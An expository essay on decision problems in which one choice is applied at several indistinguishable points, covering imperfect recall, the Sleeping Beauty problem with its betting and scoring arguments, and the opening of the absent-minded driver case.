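# Choosing once for several indistinguishable copies

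## What it means for one choice to be used several times

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and how likely it thinks each outcome is. In most textbook problems, the agent makes each choice once. In a smaller group of problems, a single choice takes effect at several places or times, and the agent cannot tell which of them it is at. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a person wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and never remembers an earlier waking. A driver may be unable to tell the first exit of a highway from the second. Someone may have duplicated or simulated the agent, or may be running one program on many machines. The moments, people or program runs in such a problem are *indistinguishable copies*, meaning that the agent has the same choice and the same information in each case and so cannot tell which case it is in.

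There are two natural ways to decide what to do in such a case. The agent can compare the rules it might follow beforehand and pick the one with the best average result, or it can wait until it is in the situation, form a belief about where it is, and pick the act that looks best from there. If the agent forgets nothing, the two methods agree. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) takes this standard result as its starting point. The methods can disagree when there are indistinguishable copies.

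Problems in this family meet three conditions. First, one rule fixes the action wherever the agent acts. Second, the agent applies that rule at several decision points that it cannot tell apart. Third, between one application and the next, it learns nothing that could change its answer. Two strangers with identical information fail the first condition, since they may reason quite differently. An agent choosing at several numbered doors fails the second, because the numbers tell the doors apart. The third adds to the second by ruling out a conclusion or an order that the agent remembers after forgetting the facts behind it. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out that someone who cannot memorise a detailed report may still remember what it told them to do. The third condition also makes any disagreement between the two methods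 puzzling. If the agent planned well, and has since learned nothing and changed none of its preferences, it is hard to see what reason it could have to depart from the plan.

### A tree with three decision points

Suppose an agent passes through two rooms in turn. Each room has a button, which the agent can press or leave alone. It wins 1 if it presses exactly one button, and 0 otherwise. The rooms look the same, and by the time the agent enters the second, it has forgotten ever being in the first.

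```
                        ┌─ press ── 0
          ┌─ press ─ B ─┤
          │             └─ wait ─── 1
start A ──┤
          │             ┌─ press ── 1
          └─ wait ── C ─┤
                        └─ wait ─── 0
```

Point A is the first room. Point B is the second room after a press, and point C is the second room after a wait. The agent cannot tell these three decision points apart, so they form what game theorists call an *information set*. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the agent can recognise (game theorists say "behavioural strategy"). This agent recognises only one situation, so its policy is a single number, the probability *p* of pressing.

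The agent would win every time by pressing in the first room and waiting in the second, but it cannot follow that plan because it cannot tell which room it is in. Piccione and Rubinstein include this restriction in their definition of a strategy, which must give the same instruction at every point of an information set. They also rule out any outside aid, such as a note the agent leaves itself, that would restore what it has forgotten.

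The agent can leave the act to chance, pressing with probability *p* each time. It presses and then waits with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and waits and then presses with the same probability, so its expected payoff is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 if it always presses or always waits, and reaches its maximum of 1/2 at *p* = 1/2. Pressing with probability 1/2 is therefore *ex ante optimal*, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the situation begins. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) describes the standpoint behind this definition, in which players choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them.

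The agent has to toss the coin separately in each room. If it tossed once before setting out and followed the result in both rooms, its two acts would always match and it would win nothing. This also assumes that the agent has a coin, and Piccione and Rubinstein consider it far from obvious that a rational agent always has one. Without a coin, this agent can get at most 0.

The tree involves two kinds of forgetting. An agent has *imperfect recall* if it lacks, at a later decision point, information it had at an earlier one. At B, the agent has already pressed a button but no longer knows it. *Absentmindedness* is the kind of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once, as it does here from A to B. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, explain the difference in terms of memory. An absentminded player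 may forget whether she acted at all, as well as which action she took.

If the second room is painted blue, the agent has imperfect recall without absentmindedness. It knows when it is in the second room but still forgets what it did in the first, so A forms one information set and B and C another. It can plan to press in the plain room and wait in the blue one, which wins 1 for certain, so forgetting does not reduce what it wins.

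That contrast holds generally. Piccione and Rubinstein show, following a 1957 result by the mathematician John Isbell, that without absentmindedness no randomised policy beats the best deterministic one. If each course of events meets an information set at most once, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of each probability the agent sets there, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. In the two identical rooms, the same probability enters twice and is multiplied by itself, so the payoff curves and its maximum can lie between the ends.

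The vocabulary goes back to Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper on extensive games, which are games drawn as trees. Kuhn divided each player's moves into information sets and required a strategy to make the same choice at every move in a set. But, as *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) recounts, he also required that no two moves in an information set lie on the same play, which excludes absentmindedness.

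Some theorists still think the exclusion is right. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger define a choice as a set of complete courses of events, and they do not allow two choices available at the same information set to overlap. The two-room tree breaks this rule. The course "press, then wait" belongs to "press", because it is still possible after pressing at A, and also to "wait", because waiting at B brings it about. Their underlying objection is that an agent should not regard as possible something that its own choice can prevent.

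This seems to be a complaint about how to draw the situation, which can certainly arise, since people forget and programs run twice. One could redraw the rooms as a game between two separate agents, but that game has a solution in which one agent presses and the other waits, for a payoff of 1, and no single policy can achieve this. The redrawn version therefore also has to assume that the two agents act alike, which is the first of the three conditions.

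### Where the repetition comes from

The tree looks the same whatever the cause of the repetition, and there are at least three quite different causes.

Imperfect recall is named for memory loss, but it doesn't require forgetting in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that a driver at the seventeenth exit may have a perfect picture of every exit so far and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth. Battigalli and Generoso object that the usual game trees fail to distinguish the information that the rules give a player from the information that the player remembers. Different combinations of the two can produce the same information sets. For example, a player may satisfy perfect recall because she has an excellent memory, or because the rules provide repeated reminders of everything she has seen.

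A choice can be used several times without any failure of memory. In their course slides *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a player who sends two proxies into a game with the same strategy, where neither proxy knows whether the other has arrived before it. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) add two examples, one in which users run the same source code in many contexts and one in which someone simulates an agent before it acts in the real world. They treat all the runs as one agent with imperfect recall, since no run has access to what another has seen.

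The third cause is organisation. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with a reading in which the decision maker is a body of many agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions. Headquarters issues one instruction to all of them, either because instructions have to be simple or because the agents cannot communicate. The idea is slightly older than Isbell's paper. In *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation working paper, Thompson (1952) suggested thinking of a "player" as a team that may be unable to agree on a common strategy between plays or to communicate adequately during a play.

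An organisation, a forgetful person and a set of duplicates can all produce the same arithmetic, but different assumptions are natural in each case. In an organisation, someone writes the instruction at a planning stage, and the members are stipulated to want the same thing. A forgetful person may have planned the evening or may find themselves in the middle of it without a plan. Duplicates may never have had anyone plan for them, and each may care more about its own fate than about the others'. Advice that suits an organisation may therefore not suit a duplicate. The calculation in the two-room case doesn't settle this, because it assumes a single payoff that every copy wants to maximise.

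### Payoffs that add up and payoffs that interact

If every press added 1 to the total, the agent should always press, and it could see this without considering the other room. In the original version, a press is worth 1 if the agent waits in the other room, but it spoils the win if the agent presses there too.

Tewolde and colleagues calculate the expected payoff of a policy by multiplying the payoff at each endpoint of the tree by the probabilities of all the moves leading to it, then adding the results. The sum is a polynomial in the probabilities that the agent sets. When every press pays 1, the sum is 2*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2*p*. In the original version, it is 2*p* − 2*p*². The squared term is the effect of the two acts in combination, and it disappears when the payoffs of the copies add up.

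Even when the payoffs from each choice simply add up, the agent has to take account of how often it will make the choice, because the number of copies may depend on chance. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, an agent is equally likely to go down a path with one decision point or a path with two, and it cannot tell the three points apart. At each point it can accept a bet that gains $1.10 on the short path and loses $1 on the long one. An agent who always accepts ends up $1.10 ahead half the time and $2 behind the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents.

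An act can also determine whether there will be any later copies. For example, a driver who leaves the highway never reaches the next exit. The payoffs at different decision points then interact, even if nothing else connects those points.

### What an agent believes and what it thinks it controls

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Before the betting problem begins, the agent's credence in the short path is 1/2. The agent calculates the expected payoff of an act by weighting the payoff of each possible result by its credence in that result.

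A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which copy one is, or where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. An agent in the two-room problem can know for certain that it will visit both rooms and still be unsure whether this is the first. Such beliefs may depend on the agent's policy. The more often it presses, the more likely it is to be at B when in the second room. Piccione and Rubinstein note that this dependence fits badly with Savage's classical decision theory, in which the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does.

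There are two main rules for forming self-locating beliefs. *Generalised thirding* makes credences proportional to how often the agent can expect to visit each decision point. In the betting problem it gives each of the three points 1/3, which is also each point's share of visits if the agent repeats the problem many times. *Generalised double halving* weights each course of events that reaches the information set at least once by its prior probability. It therefore leaves the short path at 1/2, however many decision points lie on the long one. The names come from Sleeping Beauty, where the rules give heads 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. Piccione and Rubinstein, who defined both rules under other names, had no firm view about which is right.

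Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses by what its present act causes, holding the other copies' choices fixed. If the agent in the two rooms expects to press in the other room with probability *p*, pressing now wins with probability 1 − *p* and waiting wins with probability *p*. It therefore prefers to wait if *p* is above 1/2 and to press if *p* is below 1/2. It is content to follow its plan only if *p* is exactly 1/2.

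Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses an act by what it is evidence for, including that the other copies choose the same. An EDT agent who considers pressing for certain expects to press in both rooms and win nothing. It compares values of *p* as applied in both rooms, finds that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is highest at 1/2, and also keeps to the plan. One press is evidence of the other because the same rule produces both, and this does not require either press to cause the other.

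The bet shows that beliefs and decision theory have to be judged together, because the halver's mistake comes from combining double halving with CDT, and neither is enough to produce it alone. A CDT agent who uses double halving values a single acceptance at half of $1.10 minus half of $1, a gain of 5 cents, so it accepts every time and loses 45 cents on average. With thirding, the same agent gives the short path a credence of only 1/3, values an acceptance at a loss of 30 cents, and refuses. (The expected number of visits is 1.5, and 1.5 times 30 cents is the 45 cents of the original calculation.) An EDT agent can keep the halving credence and still refuse, because it counts the loss on the long path twice.

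For each case, we can then ask whether an agent reasoning from inside the situation chooses what it would have planned. An agent could instead skip this reasoning and follow the policy that is best by the prior probabilities, a procedure decision theorists call *updateless*. An agent that does reason from inside might abandon the best policy, or it might settle into a worse one. The second can happen even in the version with the blue room. Pressing in the plain room and waiting in the blue one would win every time, while an agent whose policy is to toss a coin in each room wins half the time. Yet neither CDT nor EDT gives that agent a reason to change what it does in either room alone, because pressing and waiting do equally well when the choice in the other room is made by a coin toss.

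## Sleeping Beauty: one bet or one forecast counted once or twice

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a more famous version of the bet on the short and long paths. On Sunday, researchers put a volunteer called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What should her credence then be that the coin landed heads?

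The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised the problem in unpublished work in the mid-1980s. In his version, the experiment lasted many days, and the sleeper was woken every day after one result of the toss and on a single random day after the other. In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein used the two-day structure, without the sleeper, as the fifth example in their paper on imperfect recall. Robert Stalnaker named the problem, and members of a Usenet puzzle group argued over it in 1999. Most philosophers learned of it through *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000).

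Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and the coin is fair. So "heads and Monday" deserves the same credence as "tails and Monday". All three possibilities therefore deserve equal credence, and since the coin lands heads in only one of them, heads gets 1/3.

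David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Heads keeps its 1/2, and the two tails possibilities get 1/4 each. Lewis accepted the odd consequence that if Beauty then learns it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails possibilities and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Other halfers (people who answer 1/2) keep heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, so their position is called double halving. People who side with Elga are called thirders.

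### A coupon at every waking

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon at a price *x*. The coupon pays 1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads, and Beauty knows that the same offer comes at every waking. If she always buys, then on tails she buys two coupons and makes 1 − *x* on each, and on heads she buys one and loses *x*. Her expected profit over the whole experiment is

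½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2.

This is zero when *x* is 2/3, so the ex ante optimal policy is to buy at any price below 2/3 and refuse at any price above it. At a price of 0.60, a Beauty who always buys gains 0.80 on tails and loses 0.60 on heads, for an average profit of 0.10. Leaving the purchase to chance doesn't help. If she buys with probability *p*, her average profit is *p* times as large, because the profits from the two coupons just add together.

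The researchers could also settle the bet once per experiment, for example by honouring Monday's coupon and refunding anything Beauty paid on Tuesday. The expected profit is then ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and the limit drops to 1/2.

Both limits depend only on the Sunday probability of the coin and the number of coupons that count, not on what Beauty should believe when she wakes. Yamada makes the same point about a bet on heads in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*. If the bet is offered at every waking, the fair terms are a profit of 2 on heads for every 1 staked, whatever one's view of the credences. Any other terms would make either Beauty or the bookmaker almost certain to lose money over many repetitions.

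It is at least careless to say, as people often do, that Beauty should act like a thirder when the bet pays per waking and like a halfer when it pays per experiment, because this leaves out the decision theory. The forum post *Beauty and the Bets*, written from the halfer side, calls it a misconception. A thirder who uses CDT and knows that only Monday's coupon is valid gives 1/3 to heads, where she loses *x*, 1/3 to "tails and Monday", where she makes 1 − *x*, and 1/3 to "tails and Tuesday", where nothing happens. She breaks even at 1/2, the correct limit, without changing her credences. A halfer who uses CDT gives these possibilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and breaks even at 1/3, so she pays too little even when the bet pays per experiment, which is supposed to suit halfers.

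### Four buyers

When every coupon is valid, a CDT agent considers only the coupon in front of her, because her choice now doesn't change the value of any coupon she buys at another waking. An EDT agent takes buying now as evidence that she buys at any other waking, so she counts two coupons if the coin lands tails. Counting two assumes that Beauty is sure she will act the same way on both days. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, defends this assumption by arguing that her beliefs, desires and method of deciding determine what she does and are the same at each waking.

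| Buyer | Credence in tails | Coupons counted on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Thirder with CDT | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder with EDT | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |

The two agents in the middle rows follow the best policy. The thirder with EDT counts the extra waking on tails twice, first when she raises her credence in tails and again when she doubles the payoff. She breaks even when ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) equals ⅓*x*, which gives *x* = 4/5. At a price of 0.75 she expects to gain about 0.08, but buying at that price loses 0.125 per experiment on average. The halfer with CDT doesn't count the extra waking at all, and so turns down the profitable coupon at 0.60.

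The errors grow with the number of wakings. If tails brought seven wakings, as in a week-long version of Zuboff's experiment, the best limit would be 7/8. The agents in the two middle rows would still set that limit, but the halfer with CDT would stay at 1/2 and the thirder with EDT would pay up to 49/50.

A general formula shows why the price cannot reveal the credence. If Beauty has credence *c* in tails and counts *m* coupons there, her highest price satisfies

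*x*/(1 − *x*) = *m* × *c*/(1 − *c*).

Someone who sees Beauty pay up to 2/3 can infer that the right-hand side equals 2. The 2 could come from one coupon at odds of two to one on tails, or from two coupons at even odds. Adding wakings would not show which explanation is right, since both agents' prices would rise together.

This matters beyond the puzzle because theorists have traditionally used betting odds to measure credences, which are mental states and harder to observe than bets. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* concludes that decision theory has to choose either betting odds or credences as its foundation.

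### Bets with a certain loss

The betting arguments over Sleeping Beauty began as arguments against halfers. A halfer who uses CDT loses money on average on the bet on the short and long paths, which Piccione and Rubinstein describe as a sort of money pump, but she still finishes ahead half the time. A stronger argument uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss.

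Frank Arntzenius anticipated a Dutch book against halfers in 2002. Briggs reports that he also saw its weakness, which is that a halfer takes the required bets only if she uses CDT as well. He compared the two wakings to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

Christopher Hitchcock set out the book in 2004, with one bet on Sunday and another that the bookmaker repeats at each waking. The first row of the table below gives the stakes, and the other two rows describe later books. In every case, a few added cents would make a bet that looks fair to the agent look favourable.

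| Agent who loses | Sunday bet | Later bet | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | Heads −15, tails +15 | Every waking: heads +10, tails −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Halfer who moves to 2/3 on learning it is Monday | Heads −15, tails +15 | Monday only: heads +10, tails −20 | −5 | −5 |
| Thirder with EDT | Heads +15, tails −15 | Every waking: heads −20, tails +5 | −5 | −5 |

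A halfer with CDT sees an even bet each time she wakes, and she takes it twice on tails. A halfer with EDT refuses it because she expects to lose 20 on tails and win 10 on heads.

Hitchcock's bookmaker must not be able to tell Monday from Tuesday, because a bookmaker who could might trap almost anyone, and the trap would not show a fault in the victim's beliefs. So the bookmaker goes to sleep alongside Beauty, takes the same drug, and offers the same bet whenever the two of them wake. Briggs restates the condition as a requirement that Beauty understand how and when the bets are offered, because even an innocent bookmaker might mislead her.

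Joseph Halpern's attempt to build a Dutch book against thirders fails this test. On Sunday Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and on Monday she takes one that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. She loses 5 overall either way, but only if the second bet is offered on Monday alone. If she knows that, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she declines. If the bet is offered on Tuesday too, she gains 5 overall on tails.

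In 2008, Kai Draper and Joel Pust used the second book in the table against Lewis's position. Beauty learns that it is Monday and only then hears the offer. On Lewis's view, her credence in heads is now 2/3, so she considers it fair to win 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails. EDT does not help her here, because she places this bet only once however the coin landed. Double halfers and thirders have credence 1/2 in heads at that point, so they turn the bet down. This seems the most secure of the betting arguments, because it doesn't depend on how Beauty counts her wakings.

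The third book is Briggs's own. At each waking, the thirder with EDT pays 20 for a ticket that returns 25 on tails, which is exactly her limit of 4/5. Hitchcock's book can be read the same way. The halfer with CDT in effect sells a ticket that pays 20 on tails for 10, half its face value, when it is worth two thirds under the best policy. So each of these books combines a wrong price from the table of buyers with a Sunday bet that spreads the expected loss evenly over heads and tails.

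Briggs also proves that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books in this kind of problem. A thirder with CDT and a halfer with EDT accept the same bets, those with a positive total when the payoff from each outcome is counted once per waking. An ordinary agent who bets only once would accept the same bets if the stakes were multiplied by the number of wakings. A 1973 result by Paul Teller shows that such an agent cannot be Dutch-booked if she revises her credences by the standard Bayesian rule, so neither can Beauty. The proof assumes that accepting a bet gives no evidence about how the coin landed and has no other good or bad effects. Vincent Conitzer later constructed a more elaborate experiment in which a halfer with EDT is certain to lose.

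Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the thirder's safety has a deeper explanation, because the standard Bayesian framework can represent the problem after all and thirding then satisfies the framework's usual principles. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) reaches 1/3 by changing Beauty's goal from the highest expected winnings to the fastest growth of her wealth, which is the aim of a betting rule called the Kelly criterion.

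In a simple case of the second argument, Beauty divides all her money at each waking between heads tickets and tails tickets, each of which returns double its price if it wins. If she puts a share *q* on heads each time, her wealth is multiplied by 2*q* once if the coin lands heads, and by 2(1 − *q*) twice if it lands tails. The expected logarithm of her wealth is highest when *q* is 1/3. But this calculation, like the coupon calculation, assumes that she bets twice if the coin lands tails, so it is hard to see it as independent support for a credence of 1/3.

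### What a losing bet says about a belief

Halfers can reply that the odds a person accepts depend on what is at stake as well as on what she believes. Yamada gives an example with no memory loss. Suppose a government refunds half the losses of anyone who bets and loses. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair could then happily stake a dollar on heads for a profit of only 50 cents, because a loss would cost her only 50 cents. Accepting that bet wouldn't mean she thinks heads is twice as likely as tails. The halfer with EDT can similarly say that the second waking doubles the stakes on tails without changing the probability of tails.

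The halfer with CDT cannot use this reply, since she ignores the second stake when she decides. The 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* instead defends her by accepting that she loses money but denying that this makes her irrational. In its example, Beauty can pay $40 at each waking for a ticket that returns $100 on heads. If she always buys, she gains $60 on heads and loses $80 on tails, an average loss of $10. Yet buying now raises her expected winnings by $10 whatever she does at the other waking, since she has an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $40. If refusing were the rational choice, a rational Beauty would know that she also refuses at the other waking, and a single purchase would then look profitable. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against a clone, where CDT recommends defecting and both players do worse as a result.

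A commenter on the post objected that clones may not care about each other, while all of Beauty's losses are her own. The reply was that the payoffs already include both losses, so the structure is unchanged. That seems right, but the two games differ in another way. The clone game has two players whichever way the coin lands, so thirding and halving give the same odds, and no change of belief would help a CDT agent. In Sleeping Beauty, however, a CDT agent who adopts the thirder's credences avoids the loss entirely, so it is harder for the halfer to blame the loss only on the situation.

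Yamada argues that thirders cannot use this as a reason to believe in thirding. A thirder who looks at her results over the whole week should demand a profit of 4 on heads for every 1 staked, which is another form of the mistake that a thirder with EDT makes. To get the correct 2, she has to adopt CDT and disregard any loss that her present act doesn't cause. But the long-run averages and the Dutch books consist largely of such losses. If those losses are irrelevant to what Beauty should do when she wakes, Yamada says, she cannot also cite them in support of her odds. Yamada concludes that double halfers have the best account, since they can add up the whole week's results and get 2.

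The objection is a good one against a thirder who treats the Dutch book as her reason to take a particular bet, but it is weaker if we ask how well her choices match a plan. On Sunday, a CDT agent choosing a rule for the week would cause all the purchases made under it, so she can care about their total without giving up CDT. She can then see that thirding leads her to the same purchases later. This shows that her beliefs and her decision theory work well together, but not that the beliefs are true.

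Conitzer asks in an article whether rational choice can guide us to correct self-locating beliefs. The method is to build a decision problem, work out which choice each set of beliefs leads to, and judge which choice is sensible. In Sleeping Beauty, this rules out two of the four combinations in the table of buyers. It cannot distinguish between the other two, because buyers with either combination buy the same coupons.

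### One forecast, scored once or twice

Perhaps we could judge Beauty's credence directly, by its accuracy. Suppose she states a probability *q* for heads each time she wakes. Her squared error, or Brier score, is (1 − *q*)² if the coin landed heads and *q*² if it landed tails, and lower is better. In ordinary forecasting, someone who thinks rain is 80% likely gets the best expected score under this rule by saying 80%. A scoring rule is called *proper* if forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Scoring by the unsquared error isn't proper, because the same forecaster would do best by saying 100%.

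Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, applied the squared-error score to Sleeping Beauty and found that the result depends on how one combines the two forecasts on tails. If the scores add up, the expected total is

½(1 − *q*)² + ½ × 2*q*²,

which is lowest at *q* = 1/3. Its value there is 1/3, compared with 3/8 for a forecast of 1/2. If the two tails scores are averaged instead, the factor of 2 disappears and the minimum moves to *q* = 1/2. The expected score is then 1/4, compared with 5/18 for a forecast of 1/3. The result does not depend on the choice of the squared-error score. The Alignment Forum post *Sleeping Beauty* extends it to every strictly proper rule, meaning every rule under which an honest report is the only best one.

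So scoring the forecast once or twice makes the same difference as settling the bet once or twice. Kierland and Monton give a reason for each method. Perhaps Beauty should care about every opinion she holds during the experiment, and on tails she holds two. Or perhaps her only task at any moment is to get her present opinion right. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, she best estimates her present inaccuracy by averaging over the wakings it might be. Kierland and Monton find neither reason conclusive and consider both goals permissible, so they accept both 1/3 and 1/2 as answers.

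Briggs thinks that the choice between the two depends on one's decision theory. It helps to imagine that Beauty actually pays her score as a fine and reports whatever number she expects to cost her least. If she pays the full fine at each waking, the four agents report the following probabilities of heads:

- halfer with CDT: 1/2
- thirder with CDT: 1/3
- halfer with EDT: 1/3
- thirder with EDT: 1/5

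These reports match the coupon prices, since each is 1 minus the agent's highest price for the tails coupon. Both CDT agents report what they believe, but each EDT agent expects to pay twice on tails, so she moves her report towards tails to reduce those fines. If the researchers halve each fine on tails, so that Beauty pays the average of the two, the EDT agents report what they believe, which is 1/2 for the halfer and 1/3 for the thirder. The CDT agents then move their reports towards heads, with the halfer reporting 2/3 and the thirder 1/2.

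A good measure of accuracy shouldn't reward anyone for reporting a credence she doesn't hold. For a CDT agent, the measure that meets this requirement is total inaccuracy across awakenings, and a credence of 1/3 minimises its expected value. For an EDT agent, it is average inaccuracy, and the minimising credence is 1/2. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. These are also the two combinations that avoid the Dutch books.

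This result makes a belief about a coin depend on a theory of choice, which not everyone will accept. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* argues that a credence of 1/2 is dominated even when average accuracy is the goal, while 1/3 is not. Kierland and Monton's arithmetic is not in doubt, so the disagreement must be about which test a credence should pass. They compare expected scores, while the later article uses a dominance principle.

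### Whether anything but convention fixes the count

When Beauty bets money, the terms of the bet determine whether it counts once or twice. If she pays for two coupons, she is two payments poorer, whatever anyone thinks about self-locating belief. A forecast with no money at stake has no such terms, so scoring it twice on tails may be only a bookkeeping choice.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, makes probably the best recent case for halving. Schwarz asks how Beauty, on Sunday, should want her beliefs to change overnight if she wants them to be accurate. There are at least three ways to count her forecasts. If only the Monday forecast matters, she should wake up with credence 1/2 in heads and certainty that it is Monday. On tails, that certainty would be badly wrong on Tuesday, so Schwarz counts the Tuesday forecast too. Averaging the accuracy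 scores of the two tails forecasts leaves heads at 1/2 and gives Monday 3/4. Adding the scores gives heads 1/3 and Monday 2/3.

Schwarz prefers the average because of a different case, in which a machine may create a second copy of someone overnight. A person who adds would wake up more confident that it had done so, with no relevant evidence. Kierland and Monton raise the same worry about theories on which the whole world keeps splitting into duplicates. A person who gave such a theory even a tiny credence would become almost certain of it just by waiting.

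Schwarz also objects that adding up accuracy scores makes the total depend on the number of believers as well as on their accuracy. If scores are positive, many people with poor beliefs can outscore one person with excellent beliefs, and if scores are negative, one badly mistaken person can outscore many accurate ones. This second objection doesn't seem to affect Beauty's problem, because the coin determines how many times she wakes. Adding a constant to every score would change her expected total by the same amount whatever credence she adopts, so her best credence would still be 1/3. The objection would matter if she were choosing how many times to wake.

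Averaging also leads to Lewis's version of halving, in which Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. This makes her vulnerable again to Draper and Pust's bet, a drawback that Schwarz accepts. Kierland and Monton avoid this by scoring her again once she knows the day. Only one waking then counts, so both the total and the average give 1/2.

Thirders can answer that Beauty should follow the evidence she has when she wakes, rather than start by counting forecasts. They treat the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday as equally likely before she takes account of being awake. Being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday" and leaves three equally likely possibilities, so heads gets 1/3 without any scores being added up. Halfers may object that "heads and Tuesday" is an odd thing to call a possibility Beauty could have been in, since she is asleep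 then.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, answers this objection with a version of the case in which Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she has credence 1/2 in heads. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they have woken her today, which is less likely if the coin landed heads, because then they leave her asleep on Tuesday. Her credence in heads must therefore fall below 1/2, and with two further assumptions about what she believes in the dream, it falls to exactly 1/3. Ackermans uses only principles that Lewis's followers accept, so they cannot dismiss the argument as begging the question. They could still deny that an ordinary waking is like waking from such a dream.

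Briggs takes a further argument for thirding from Michael Titelbaum, this one aimed at double halfers. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die and puts a coloured sheet of paper in her room. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the colours are reversed. She learns nothing about the coin or the day from the colour. Suppose she sees red. Of the four equally likely combinations of coin and die, this rules out only heads with an even roll, because her only waking would then have had blue paper. One of the three remaining combinations has heads, and each of the three includes exactly one waking with red paper, so generalised double halving now also gives heads a probability of 1/3. It would have given the same answer if she had seen blue.

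The thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper. The double halfer moves from 1/2 to 1/3 on seeing a colour that has no bearing on the question. Beauty could also do without the paper and toss a coin ten times whenever she wakes. The chance of getting the same sequence on both days is less than one in a thousand, so the rule would bring her very close to 1/3. Real wakings differ in many small ways, and a double halfer who noticed the differences would hardly ever have credence 1/2.

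A halfer can resist by averaging over both tails wakings, whatever their colours, which keeps the best forecast at 1/2. This fits the view of Kierland and Monton, who describe a version with red and blue pyjamas and say that nothing essential has changed. But Beauty then has to ignore that what she sees has ruled out one of the heads combinations and neither of the tails ones, which is hard to justify if her aim is accuracy.

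Schwarz grants that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3 but argues that this does not settle what she should believe. Because she may lose information overnight, she also has to consider how her beliefs should change from one day to the next, and that consideration supports 1/2. If this is right, someone deciding on Sunday how to form later beliefs does need to ask how often one judgment counts. But for someone who has just woken up and wants to know how the coin landed, the thirder's evidence seems the better guide.

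## The absent-minded driver: the plan and the second thoughts

Unlike Beauty, who cannot change how many times she wakes, the absent-minded driver affects how many times he has to choose, because if he leaves the highway at one exit he never reaches the next. Piccione and Rubinstein used his case as the running example in their paper on imperfect recall.

A man is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. He has to take the second exit off the highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this when he makes his plan.

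```
                ┌─ leave ───── 0 (disastrous area)
bar ── exit 1 ──┤
                │                         ┌─ leave ───── 4 (home)
                └─ continue ── exit 2 ────┤

└─ continue ── 1 (motel)
```

### A driver without a coin

Suppose first that he cannot randomise. He then has only two policies. He gets 0 if he leaves whenever he sees an exit and 1 if he always continues. He cannot get home, because he would have to act differently at each exit. So he plans to continue.

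He sets off and comes to an exit. A driver with this plan passes both exits on every trip, so he gives a credence of 1/2 to being at each. (Thirding and double halving agree here because there is only one possible course of events, and it contains two decision points.) Leaving would get him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2, while continuing as planned gets him 1, so leaving now looks twice as good. Yet he always knew that he would come to an exit, and his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar.

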